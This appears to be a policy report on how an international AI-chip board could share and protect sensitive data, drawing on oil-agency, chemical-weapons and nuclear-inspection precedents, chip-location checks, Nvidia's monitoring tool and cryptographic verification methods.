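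In an invented example with p = 15, three firms make 90, 7 and 3 units. The remainder after the two largest is 3, which is below the limit of 13.5 (15% of 90), so the total is unsafe to publish. The firm that makes 7 can subtract its own output from the total of 100 and learn that its largest rival makes at most 93, which is only 3% too high. If the outputs are instead 45, 30 and 25, the remainder is 25 and the limit is 6.75, so the total passes. The firm that makes 30 can then work out only that the largest makes at most 70, which is 56% too high.

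The test assumes that nobody knows more than one firm's figure, but governments on a board often would. A government that hosts the firms making 45 and 30 can require both to report to it, then subtract both figures from 100 to learn that the third firm makes exactly 25. A version of the rule for firms that pool their data subtracts the pooled figures as well. When two of three firms' figures are known, nothing is left after the subtraction, so the total fails the test whatever the value of p. Statisticians regard such pooling between competitors as rather unlikely, but a government that regulates two of the firms can get both figures without any agreement between them.

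Readers can also work out a firm's output by comparing totals. In an example from sdcTools, a statistics office withholds the output of one small branch of an industry but publishes the total, 56,600, and the output of the other two branches, 47,600 and 8,002. Readers can subtract to find the missing figure, 998. Comparing totals over time carries the same risk. If a memory maker announces that a power failure has stopped its plant for all of May, and the monthly total falls from 100 to 75, readers can guess that the plant had been making about 25.

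Statistics offices keep the value of p secret because a firm that knows it can estimate a competitor's output more closely. If the firm that makes 30 knows that the total passed with p = 15, it can lower its upper estimate of the largest firm's output from 70 to 61 (70 ÷ 1.15). Importing states might not accept a secret p, though, because the secretariat could withhold an awkward total and they could not check whether the rule required it.

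### One firm in logic, three in memory

TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. A world total for either is therefore close to TSMC's own figure. If TSMC had 95% of the output and two smaller firms had 3% and 2%, the total would be only about 5% above TSMC's figure, so even a reader with no other information could use it as a close estimate of TSMC's output.

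High-bandwidth memory has three makers, which is enough for the simplest rule, but SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American. The South Korean government could collect production figures from its two firms, subtract them from the world total and learn Micron's exact output. The US government could learn only the combined output of the two Korean firms. A fourth maker outside South Korea would help, because Seoul could then work out only the combined output of two foreign firms, but there isn't one at present.

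A competent analyst can already work out current output roughly, because all four companies publish their revenue and outsiders can estimate chip stocks from public evidence. The figures most worth protecting are those that analysts can't easily guess, such as yields, firm expansion plans and each customer's place in the queue.

### Blunter figures

A board could ask for less precise data, but every way of blunting the figures makes them less useful.

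| Remedy | What still gets out | What the board loses |
|---|---|---|
| A year's delay | Expansion plans that are still current | Early warning of a shortage |
| Ranges, such as "90 to 110" | The approximate output of a dominant firm | Any discrepancy smaller than the range |
| Wider categories, such as all memory chips | Little about any one product | Shortages of a single component |
| An index, with the first quarter set at 100 | Growth, and all the real figures once somebody knows one of them | The quantities it needs to compare output with sales |
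| Data for the secretariat only, with a yes-or-no finding for the board | One answer per question | The chance to check the secretariat's work |

Delay protects orders but not factories, since a plant that a firm planned last year may open next year.

Reporting total output as a range protects small firms better than large ones. Suppose three firms produce 90, 7 and 3 units, and the total is reported as "90 to 110". The firm that makes 7 can estimate its largest rival's output at between 83 and 103, which is within 15% of the actual figure. If the outputs are instead 45, 30 and 25, the same range allows a government that knows the first two to estimate the third only as between 15 and 35.

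Wider categories hide the events that a board should notice. If high-bandwidth memory were a tenth of all memory output, a 30% fall in its production would lower the total by only 3%, and AI chipmakers would face a serious shortage before the board saw anything unusual.

A yes-or-no finding reveals the least. The secretariat reads the firm's records and tells the board only whether, for example, output matches declared sales to within 2%. (Cryptography can produce some totals without revealing the individual figures, even to a secretariat.) But if members can ask any yes-or-no question, they can still work out roughly how many chips a plant makes by asking whether it makes more than 50,000, then whether it makes more than 75,000, and so on. Each answer halves the possible range, so seven answers narrow it to 1/128 of its original size. The board should therefore agree on its questions in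 advance and limit how often it asks them.

The level of detail shared should depend on the task. To assess a shortage, the secretariat would usually need only a rounded ratio of orders to capacity. To examine a complaint about unfair shares, it could compare buyers without naming them, using data that is a few quarters old. To match output with sales, it would need the exact figures.

### The American request of 2021

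In late September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies in the supply chain to complete a questionnaire by 8 November. According to Daum News' *Chipmakers balk at U.S. survey arguing information is secret*, it asked chipmakers for their sales, their inventories, the names of their largest customers and each customer's share of sales. The questions quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Refuses To Disclose Clients' Data to the U.S. Govt* also covered production technologies and three years of sales by end use. Answers were voluntary, but BNN Bloomberg reports that the US warned it would compel them if necessary to learn where the chips were going and whether anyone was hoarding them.

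Lawmakers and executives in Taiwan and South Korea resisted the US request for chip supply chain data, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021) reports that TSMC said it would not hand over confidential client information. A Taiwanese minister, Kung Ming-hsin, gave customers the same assurance, Taiwan News reported. Chinese industry watchers quoted in Shen's *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others* feared that the answers would help Washington target its sanctions.

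The firms replied but withheld the most sensitive information, which concerned their customers. TSMC met the deadline and said its answers disclosed no confidential customer information, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Samsung also left out customer information after consulting the Commerce Department, citing its contracts.

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2022) received more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer, and published medians. For example, the median demand reported by buyers was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. A median, the middle value in a list, doesn't identify anyone among dozens of buyers, but among three memory makers it would be the exact figure of one of them.

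The American request showed that a government can measure a shortage without customer names, but that it is much harder to establish who is hoarding without them. A board that had to judge fair shares would meet the same refusals to name customers. The way the department used the results also gave foreign firms a reason for caution. Asian firms had supplied data, and the department announced the results in *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need for Congress to Pass U.S. Innovation*, a press release that argued for $52 billion in support for domestic chipmaking. Firms might be more candid with a secretariat that has no industry of its own.

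### Oil companies and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA, not the IAEA) has collected similar data from oil companies since the 1970s. Industrial countries founded it in November 1974, after an oil crisis in which they had failed to act together. Its first executive director, Ulf Lantzke, thought a lack of information was the decisive reason they had failed.

The founding treaty, reprinted in Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, requires members to report on the oil companies in their territory, including their current production and expected changes, stocks, costs, prices, and how they allocate crude oil among customers. A chip board would want similar information. The treaty excludes manufacturing processes, individual sales and customer lists from reporting, and members must report in a way that does not harm competition.

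According to the IEA's official history of its first twenty years, companies normally reported to their own governments, which combined the figures before sending them to Paris. The secretariat could combine them further before other members saw them. *International and Domestic Information Systems on the International Oil Market* (Lock, 1979) confirms that most of the data reached the agency without company names.

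Some members wanted more detail, while others thought totals were enough. In May 1976 the agency's board adopted what became known as the Chairman's Compromise. If the totals contained an anomaly, the executive director could ask a government to go through the figures with his staff, company by company if necessary. The secretariat could not share those figures with other governments or oil companies. The agency used the procedure the following year.

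In an emergency, companies report directly to the secretariat as well as to governments, and their reports cover five months, including two future months. The agency activated this reporting system in 1979 and 1990. If the secretariat finds that members have lost, or will lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7% of their consumption, a committee of governments has 48 hours to meet and review the data. The measures for saving and sharing oil then take effect unless the board votes by a special majority to stop or change them. This is a good model for a finding that a board can challenge but can't easily ignore. However, the agency had never activated the sharing system by 1994, when the history appeared, so that important part of the model was untested.

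American law follows the same pattern. Under the U.S. Code's *Exchange of information with International Energy Agency* (2021), officials must combine commercial information so that, as far as feasible, nobody can identify the company it came from. In an emergency, they may send the agency more detailed data on oil allocation. At other times, they may send company data if the President certifies that the agency's security will prevent the data from reaching another country in identifiable form. A company that expects harm can petition the President.

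A chip board could copy the Chairman's Compromise more easily than it could copy the use of national totals. A country with several oil companies can hide each company's figure in a national total, but a Dutch total for the most advanced lithography machines would be ASML's figure. The agency's members also shared an interest as oil consumers, and the big exporters they worried about were not on its board, whereas a broadened chip board would include both buyers and sellers.

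Totals also leave some discrepancies unexplained. *International Energy Agency* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined the "missing barrels" in the agency's 1998 statistics, which were oil counted in supply but not accounted for by consumption or known stocks. Missing barrels may mislead traders about prices, but missing chips might be held by smugglers, and a board would need company records to find out.

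### Competition law

Pooling companies' plans can be illegal even when governments ask for it. If three memory makers each know that the other two will not expand next year, they can all hold back, and prices stay high without any explicit agreement. Importing states would be among those paying the higher prices. The danger is greatest when the pooled data are plans that name firms and smallest when they are old totals.

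Oil companies delayed joining some of the IEA's early preparations because sharing information could expose them to antitrust suits. Under American law, private plaintiffs could sue them for three times the damage. Congress gave the companies a legal defence in 1975, subject to rules on what they could share, what records they kept and how the government monitored them. But the defence needed periodic renewal and briefly lapsed at least once, and the companies worried about it again during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. In Europe, they relied on a letter from a senior competition official until the European Commission granted a formal ten-year exemption in 1983, which it later extended.

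A chip board would need similar protection in the United States, the European Union, South Korea and probably elsewhere before it brought chipmakers together to discuss future output. The risk is smaller if each firm reports separately to the secretariat and never sees another firm's answers. But legal protection for the firms would not stop governments from passing on what they learned. If a South Korean official worked out Micron's output from a world total, competition law would not assure Micron that Samsung would never hear of it.

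### Business secrets in a trade dispute

An importing state that complained of unfair treatment would usually need the supplier's own records to prove it. Brazil was in that position in 1998, when it accused Canada at the World Trade Organization (WTO) of subsidising the Canadian aircraft industry. The panel adopted special procedures to protect business secrets. Canada had proposed rules for this, but Brazil wanted wider access, including for its advisers and other participating governments, and the right to read documents away from the WTO's premises.

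Both sides asked the Appellate Body to apply the procedures on appeal too. According to the WTO's report on the case, the Appellate Body held a hearing on their request on 10 June 1999 and ruled the next day that its ordinary confidentiality rules were sufficient.

Canada still withheld information about loans from its export credit agency, although Carnegie and Carson believe the agency's records could have helped clear Canada. Brazil wanted the panel to infer from the refusal that Canada had something to hide. The panel declined to do so, and the Appellate Body found no legal error in that decision, according to *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government account. Brazil therefore lost this part of the case, though it won on two other Canadian programmes.

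Secure procedures would be of little use to a complaining state if the supplier could decline to use them. A chip board could let its secretariat presume that allocation data are unfavourable to a party that refuses to hand them over despite an offer of secure handling. The American rule of November 2026 already contains a similar presumption for data centres that won't identify their customers. A party should be able to rebut the board's presumption with other evidence. If a firm's government had forbidden it to answer, as South Korea's technology law might allow, the presumption should count against the government, because applying it to the firm would be unfair.

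## Technical ways to check a claim without seeing the data

A firm that refuses to hand over its records may still agree to prove one fact about them. Cryptographers have several methods for this, and nuclear weapons inspectors have built machines for a similar purpose. The table lists the methods and machines that a broadened board could use.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What stays hidden | What still leaks | Maturity |
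|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (a sealed declaration) | A list and some random values | Codes, and later any lines the owner opens | Unopened lines | The length of the list, unless padded | Standard technique |
| Private set intersection | Two lists of serial numbers | The numbers on both | All the others | The length of each list | In commercial use |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each firm's figure | A total, or a yes or no | The separate figures | Whatever readers can work out from the answer | Used in auctions and pay surveys |
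| Zero-knowledge proof | A sealed figure and a claim about it | Proof of the claim | The figure | The claim itself | Routine for simple claims, impractical for AI training runs |
| Signal-delay check | A chip's timed reply | Its greatest possible distance from a server | The exact address | Rough location, and when the chip is online | Prototype |
| Secure hardware | Readings inside a chip | A signed pass or fail | The readings | Anything a design flaw exposes | Partly on sale, unproven against governments |

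### Sealed declarations

Suppose an importing state will tell a board where its 20,000 advanced chips are only if somebody accuses it of diverting them. It can still put its answer on record now by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. The state hashes each line of its list and deposits the codes. If somebody accuses it, the state reveals the relevant lines, and the secretariat hashes them to check that the codes match. Nobody knows how to find a second text with the same code, so the state can't rewrite its list to suit the accusation.

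Hashing the serial numbers alone would not hide them. If only ten million serial numbers are possible, anyone with a laptop can hash them all in seconds and compare the results with the deposited codes.

The state can prevent this by adding a secret random value, r, to each line before hashing it:

code = H(r, serial number, building)

A 128-bit r has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine making a billion billion guesses a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all with a single serial number. The state reveals r only when it opens the line. Every line needs its own r, because if they all shared one, opening one line would let readers go back to guessing the rest.

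The state now has to guard the file of random values to keep the declaration secret. The number of codes also reveals the number of chips, unless the state adds dummy lines. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar scheme for declaring nuclear warheads.

### Comparing lists and adding totals

In the invented case of the 3,400 missing chips, the police might want to know whether the serial numbers they have found are on the manufacturer's list, when neither side wants to show its list to the other. With private set intersection, they can find the matches and nothing else. Both sides turn each serial number into a number h by an agreed rule. The manufacturer then raises h to a secret power a, and the police raise it to a secret power b. The method works because the order doesn't matter:

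(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

For example, suppose h is 5, a is 3 and b is 7, and each side keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. If the manufacturer goes first, 5 becomes 10 and then 14. If the police go first, 5 becomes 17 and then 14.

The police raise each number on their list to a secret power, b, and send the results to the manufacturer. The manufacturer raises those results to its own secret power, a, and returns them along with its own list, raised to a alone. The police then raise the manufacturer's list to b and look for results that appear in both lists. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret powers.

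A dishonest user could enter all ten million possible serial numbers and learn the other side's entire list. The rules would have to limit the number of entries, or require proof that the police have each chip. Technology companies use related methods to check whether a customer's password is on a list of stolen ones without seeing the password.

Secure multi-party computation lets several firms calculate a joint result without showing their figures to anyone, even a secretariat. For example, three memory makers might produce 45, 30 and 25 units. Each splits its figure into three random shares whose sum ends in that figure written as three digits (045 for the first maker), keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

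| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes 45 | 712 | 118 | 215 | 045 |
| B makes 30 | 401 | 377 | 252 | 030 |
| C makes 25 | 093 | 840 | 092 | 025 |
| Last three digits of the column total | 206 | 335 | 559 | 100 |

Each firm announces only the total of its own column. The three totals give the joint output, 100. Firm B has seen 118 from A and 840 from C, but it cannot work out from these numbers how much either firm produces.

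The method hides the inputs, but the answer can still reveal them. If the published total is 100, a government that knows two of the three figures can subtract them to get the third. The board should therefore ask for a less revealing answer, such as a yes or no. The memory makers and chip designers could calculate whether memory deliveries match the declared output of accelerators to within 2%, and announce only that result. This is more work than adding three numbers, but existing software can do it. In 2008 about 1,200 Danish farmers used the method to trade sugar-beet contracts without disclosing their bids, and Boston employers have used it to measure the gap between men's and women's pay.

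### Proving a claim about a hidden number

A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner of data convince someone that a statement about the data is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a country declares 20,000 chips at five sites but won't say how many are at each. It can seal each site's figure in a type of cryptographic commitment that lets others add the figures without opening them. The secretariat combines the five sealed figures, the country opens only the sum, and everyone sees that it is 20,000.

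A country with 25,000 chips could cheat by inventing a sixth site, sealing a figure of minus 5,000 for it, and reporting a total of 20,000. To rule this out, the country has to prove in zero knowledge that every sealed figure is between 0 and, say, 100,000. In one simple kind of proof, the secretariat picks one of two challenges at random in each round. An honest country can answer either, but a cheat can prepare for only one and is caught half the time. A cheat's chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

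A data centre could use the same technique to prove that it rents a Chinese customer less computing power than the American licensing threshold, without disclosing how much. Some cryptocurrencies already use such proofs to hide the size of payments.

Proving how somebody trained an AI model is much harder. Ansari cites Shavit, who found zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at that scale. Shavit suggested that developers save snapshots of a model during training so that inspectors can rerun parts of the training on computers both sides trust. Ansari says this still needs research. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, of which four included cryptographic proof of training and seven included on-site inspectors.

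### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server at a known place can limit how far away a chip is by timing its reply. The server sends a random challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, so another machine can't answer in its place without the key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

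d = 300 × t / 2 kilometres away

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km, so it cannot be in mainland China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. But a reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km, so it could be in Shenzhen or in a Malaysian data centre with a poor connection.

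Avellar and Grunewald describe ways to evade the check. An operator can delay replies by routing them indirectly or speed them up with private fibre, and an intruder who controls the server can falsify the measurements. Light in fibre travels at about 200 km per millisecond, so a direct cable from Shenzhen could cut the reply time to about 26 milliseconds. That would meet a limit of 30 milliseconds but not one of 4.

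A strict limit on response time requires servers close to the data centres and reveals the chips' locations more precisely. A chip that meets a half-millisecond limit must be within 75 km of the server, and measurements from several servers narrow the area further. Such precision could expose a hidden government cluster. Repeated checks would also show when chips arrive, leave or go offline. The board needs only the number of chips that passed and failed in each country.

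Researchers have tested a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100 chips. Two estimates of the cost, both drawn from an earlier study by Brass and Aarne, are small for a chip company. Avellar and Grunewald give under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari gives less than $1 million over several years for set-up and maintenance.

The check works only when chips are installed and connected, so it can't follow them through ports and warehouses. Bloomberg found Nvidia servers in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that they had first gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. If the operator in Shanghai kept such servers off the internet, they would not reply to the check, but neither would a chip that was broken or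 in storage.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that needs no network and reveals almost nothing about the site. An inspector picks a serial number at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, n requests catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the chips are missing, asking to see 59 chips chosen at random gives a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. A smuggler could fly one chip back from China in a day to meet a request, but doing so repeatedly would be risky. Removing chips for inspection would be a modest burden, because data centres already swap out faulty ones, about nine in every 2,000 a year in one study. Importing states might prefer to send the chips to the board's own office.

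### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The Decoder relays a Reuters report that the tool can infer which country a chip is in from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. When Nvidia described the finished product in May 2026, it explained how the tool checks that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but not how it checks location. A small program on the customer's machine collects data, and the chip signs evidence about its configuration. An Nvidia service compares this evidence with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. These integrity checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

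A board would want a limited answer like the pass-or-fail result, but the tool collects much more. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that it also collects data on power use, the share of time chips are busy, memory traffic and the performance of the links between machines. A competitor could use these figures to guess whether a data centre was losing customers or had started a large training run.

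Nvidia first made the tool optional. In November 2026 it reportedly began requiring South-East Asian cloud firms to use the tool if they wanted official partner status, though it did not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the tool then covered more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips, including other makers' products, that Epoch AI estimates exist. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia set no date for the new requirement and did not say exactly how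 audits would check location.

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. This can be software, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits". The bill does not force companies to install tracking hardware or remote off-switches. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random, because an operator who knows the date can move the evidence.

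Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the chip industry's association as calling the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in September a Washington research centre found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option in the bill.

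The chip bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last congressional leader whose consent it needed had by then agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The chip bill would also require chipmakers to tell the US government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An importing state would still depend on Washington to pass those warnings on.

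### Lessons from nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors worked on the same problem decades earlier. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead component, they have to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal the weapon's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution called an information barrier. A detector and a simple computer sit inside a closed box, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The box could check whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. The IAEA has many inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons, so the two powers could not let the agency see more than the light.

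In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a device that could check a claim about nuclear material without revealing the measurements. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007 and practised inspection procedures on a mock warhead that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The project between the United States, Russia and the IAEA ended without any routine inspections.

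The hardest part was getting both sides to trust the box. The weapon's owner needed to know that it revealed nothing beyond what its light showed, and the inspector needed to know that the light was accurate. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart.

In 2014, Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston designed a method that avoids recording the secret. The owner gives each detector a hidden starting count. If a genuine warhead should add 700, the owner starts the detector at 300, and the inspector sees 1,000. A different object would give a different total. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on a warhead already accepted as genuine and which to use on the one under test, so the owner can't adjust the starting counts to suit a fake. A team at Princeton later tested the principle on ordinary metal objects.

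The equivalent on a chip is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that even the chip's owner can't read or alter. In principle it could read a chip's activity log and sign a single statement, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed limit. The H100 has such an environment, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that existing versions did not yet work across the many chips a large training run needs. He also noted that researchers had repeatedly broken Intel's earlier version, SGX, in some cases by exploiting side effects of its normal operation.

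The H100 chip already counts its own calculations, but its designers built the counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's basic software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure counter, and another four years to get it into enough chips. He thinks the aim should be hardware that shows signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because no chip will withstand every attack by a government.

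### False entries and foreign hardware

All these methods can show that two sets of data agree, but not that the original data were true. In the Super Micro case, serial numbers were allegedly copied onto dummy servers, so an inspector who checked them with private set intersection would have found a perfect match. Avellar and Grunewald suggest switching on the suspect chip and having it sign a challenge, which a dummy can't do.

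Nobody can challenge a chip that its owner never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to become the weakest point of any agreement if dangerous AI needs less computing power over time, because smaller sites are harder to find. A registry could cover new chips from the factory onwards, but somebody would still have to find existing ones.

Importing states also have to trust hardware designed by companies in supplier states. Nvidia puts the keys in its chips and runs the service that determines whether the chips pass. It publishes the monitoring program's code, so an importing state can check what the program collects, but not what else the chip might do. The American Bazaar reports that China's cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in to ask about possible backdoors. In August 2025, Nvidia responded to similar suspicions by saying that its chips "do not and should not have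 kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

The suspicion also extends to what chips may do in the future. Foster plans a stricter bill next year under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. A government that accepted location checks now could reasonably fear that it was helping to build a way to switch the chips off.

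Importing states could reduce their dependence by running some of the timing servers themselves or asking the secretariat to do so. Ansari describes a proposal for a separate security processor with a published design that outsiders could examine, though they would still need to know that the factory had followed it. Nuclear researchers had the same worry, and in 2019 Moritz Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier using a processor from the 1970s. The processor had only a few thousand transistors, and its designers could not have planned to cheat a warhead inspection decades later. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far too many for an importing state to check one by one.

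## Who should see what: secretariat, small committee and full board

Cryptography can reduce how much evidence people have to read, but somebody still has to read the informant's report and decide whether to believe it. A broadened board could give that job to all its members, to a small committee with security clearances, or to its secretariat alone. There is no chip board to study, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on the nuclear and chemical cases.

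| | Every member sees everything | A cleared committee sees the evidence and reports | Only the secretariat sees it, and the board gets findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak | High, with perhaps a thousand readers | Moderate, with about ten readers and their advisers | Lowest, though staff can leak and hackers need only one target |
| Willingness to supply intelligence | Low | Fair, if suppliers have some say over who the readers are | Highest |
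| Accused state's ability to answer | Best, if it has a seat and so gets the file | Fair, since the committee can test its answers against the file | Depends on what the secretariat asks |
| Importing states' trust | High at first | Depends on who picks the committee | Low, unless an outsider checks the work |

If every board member had full access, supplier states would submit only information they were willing to see published. All members would be able to read the files, but the files would contain little information. Supplier states would still refuse licences because of evidence they had not shared, and importing states would probably lose trust.

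### How the chemical weapons system works

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty under which states destroy their chemical weapons and let inspectors into chemical plants. It shares some information with all members and restricts the rest to its secretariat. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, every member routinely receives the other members' declarations and general reports on what inspections achieve. Most other confidential information goes only to people who need it for their work.

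The confidentiality policy, most recently set out in OPCW (2017), has three classification levels. The last column of the table lists what a chip board might put at each level.

| Marking | Harm from a leak | Examples at the OPCW | Possible chip equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a state or a firm | General inspection results, routine letters | Rounded national chip counts |
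| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection plans and reports, unpublished production methods | The inspection report on a named data centre |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, site plans, customer lists with the quantity sold to each | Yields, allocation data, diversion intelligence |

According to an OPCW (2008) handbook, a state has "ultimate authority" over the classification level of whatever it submits. The level determines how a document must be handled but not who receives it, so every other member state will receive a state's annual declaration even if it is marked Highly Protected. A paper that combines several documents gets at least the highest marking among them, because the combination can reveal more than any of its parts.

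States in the chemical weapons treaty accept this partly because each submits its own declarations and reads the others'. A chip board would be equally reciprocal only if supplier states declared their production as importing states declared their data centres.

A chip board should not copy the OPCW's text word for word, though. The Annex allows the release of any information if the state "to which the information refers" consents. That works when a state declares its own factories, because it is both the source and the subject. Diversion intelligence comes from one state and refers to another, so on a literal reading an accused state could agree to publish a supplier's file about one of its warehouses, even if the file identified an informant. The OPCW's policy would probably prevent this, because it also requires the provider's written consent before the secretariat declassifies anything.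 A chip board's rules should state explicitly that the provider decides whether information is released.

The OPCW's rules, unlike the IAEA's, also bind governments. A member must protect the information it receives about as well as its own comparable secrets. If asked, it must explain how it handles that information and name the people who have seen it. The Director-General must investigate any member's complaint of a leak. He writes a full report for those directly involved, including any accused employee, and a version without secrets for other members who ask. If a government appears responsible, it must help the inquiry and take legal action, and the Director-General can bring the matter to the 41-member Executive Council. However, members only have to cooperate "to the extent possible", and each decides how its own law applies.

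A Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between a member and the organisation over a breach. It has 20 members, four from each of five regions. It first tries mediation, normally through a panel with one person from each region. If mediation fails, it can only recommend a solution, unless the dispute is between two states that have both agreed to accept a binding ruling.

The commission has had little to do. It received no disputes between its creation in 1997 and May 2016 (OPCW 2016). Members updated its procedures in November 2022, according to the document list on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page. In May 2024 it held another practice exercise on an invented case, this time with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration (Melono 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). Members may have had few complaints, or they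 may have seen little point in a procedure that usually ends in advice.

Members of the OPCW commission serve in a personal capacity, but this may not make them independent. The list for 2023 to 2025 includes nationals of Russia, Ukraine, China and Iran. The Iranian member, Reza Najafi, has the same name as Iran's ambassador to the IAEA. If they are the same man, a government accused of leaking information to Iran or its rivals would have reason to object to him. Iran wanted the IAEA to set up a similar commission. If a chip board sets one up, it should exclude serving diplomats from membership.

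### The attempted hack of 2018

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian officers outside a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The boot of their hired car held equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury, and on an alleged chemical attack in Syria, Russia's ally. The Dutch government expelled the men, who had diplomatic passports, and made the case public in October. Russia said the men had been on a routine visit.

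Russia belonged to the OPCW and sat on its Executive Council. The day before the Dutch stopped the officers, the organisation had given all members access to its classified report on Salisbury, which included the name and structure of the poison. Russia could therefore read the findings without hacking, but a break-in could have given it material that members don't receive, such as drafts, staff emails and the names of witnesses.

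Restricting evidence to the secretariat would make a chip board's computers a similar target. An intercepted message is safest if it is never put on those computers. The OPCW's Annex allows plans and photographs to stay locked up at the inspected plant. A supplier state could keep the message at its embassy and let a few authorised people read it there. It could also give the secretariat a hash of the file, the short code used for sealed declarations, so that readers could later check that nobody had altered the file.

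In a second incident that week, on 14 April, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly quoted what he said were confidential results from a Swiss laboratory, which mentioned a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied that a related substance had been in a control sample, which it uses to check laboratories' work. It had to explain part of its quality control in public to correct the misleading impression. A rule that binds only staff would not have applied to Lavrov.

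### The Douma leaks

The OPCW's most damaging leaks were of its own staff's work. In March 2019 its fact-finding team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018. In May a website run by critics of the inquiry published an internal engineering assessment, which argued that two gas cylinders had more likely been placed there by hand than dropped from the air.

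The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) attributes the assessment to a former inspector, identified as Inspector A, who had a minor supporting role in the Douma inquiry. He recruited university professors to help him, against instructions. He wrote to them from a personal Gmail account and gave them a USB drive containing Highly Protected documents and images. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Inspector B left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing confidential details with staff.

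Both men had signed secrecy agreements, and both refused to cooperate with the investigators. The investigators interviewed 29 other people as witnesses. The report calls the breaches serious but finds too little evidence that either man sent the document to the website. Under the policy, the organisation can censure former staff, refuse to rehire them or cut their financial entitlements, and in serious cases lift their immunity from prosecution. Such penalties may not deter someone who thinks he is exposing an error. According to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*, WikiLeaks published six more internal documents in November and December 2019, four of them about the team's interim report.

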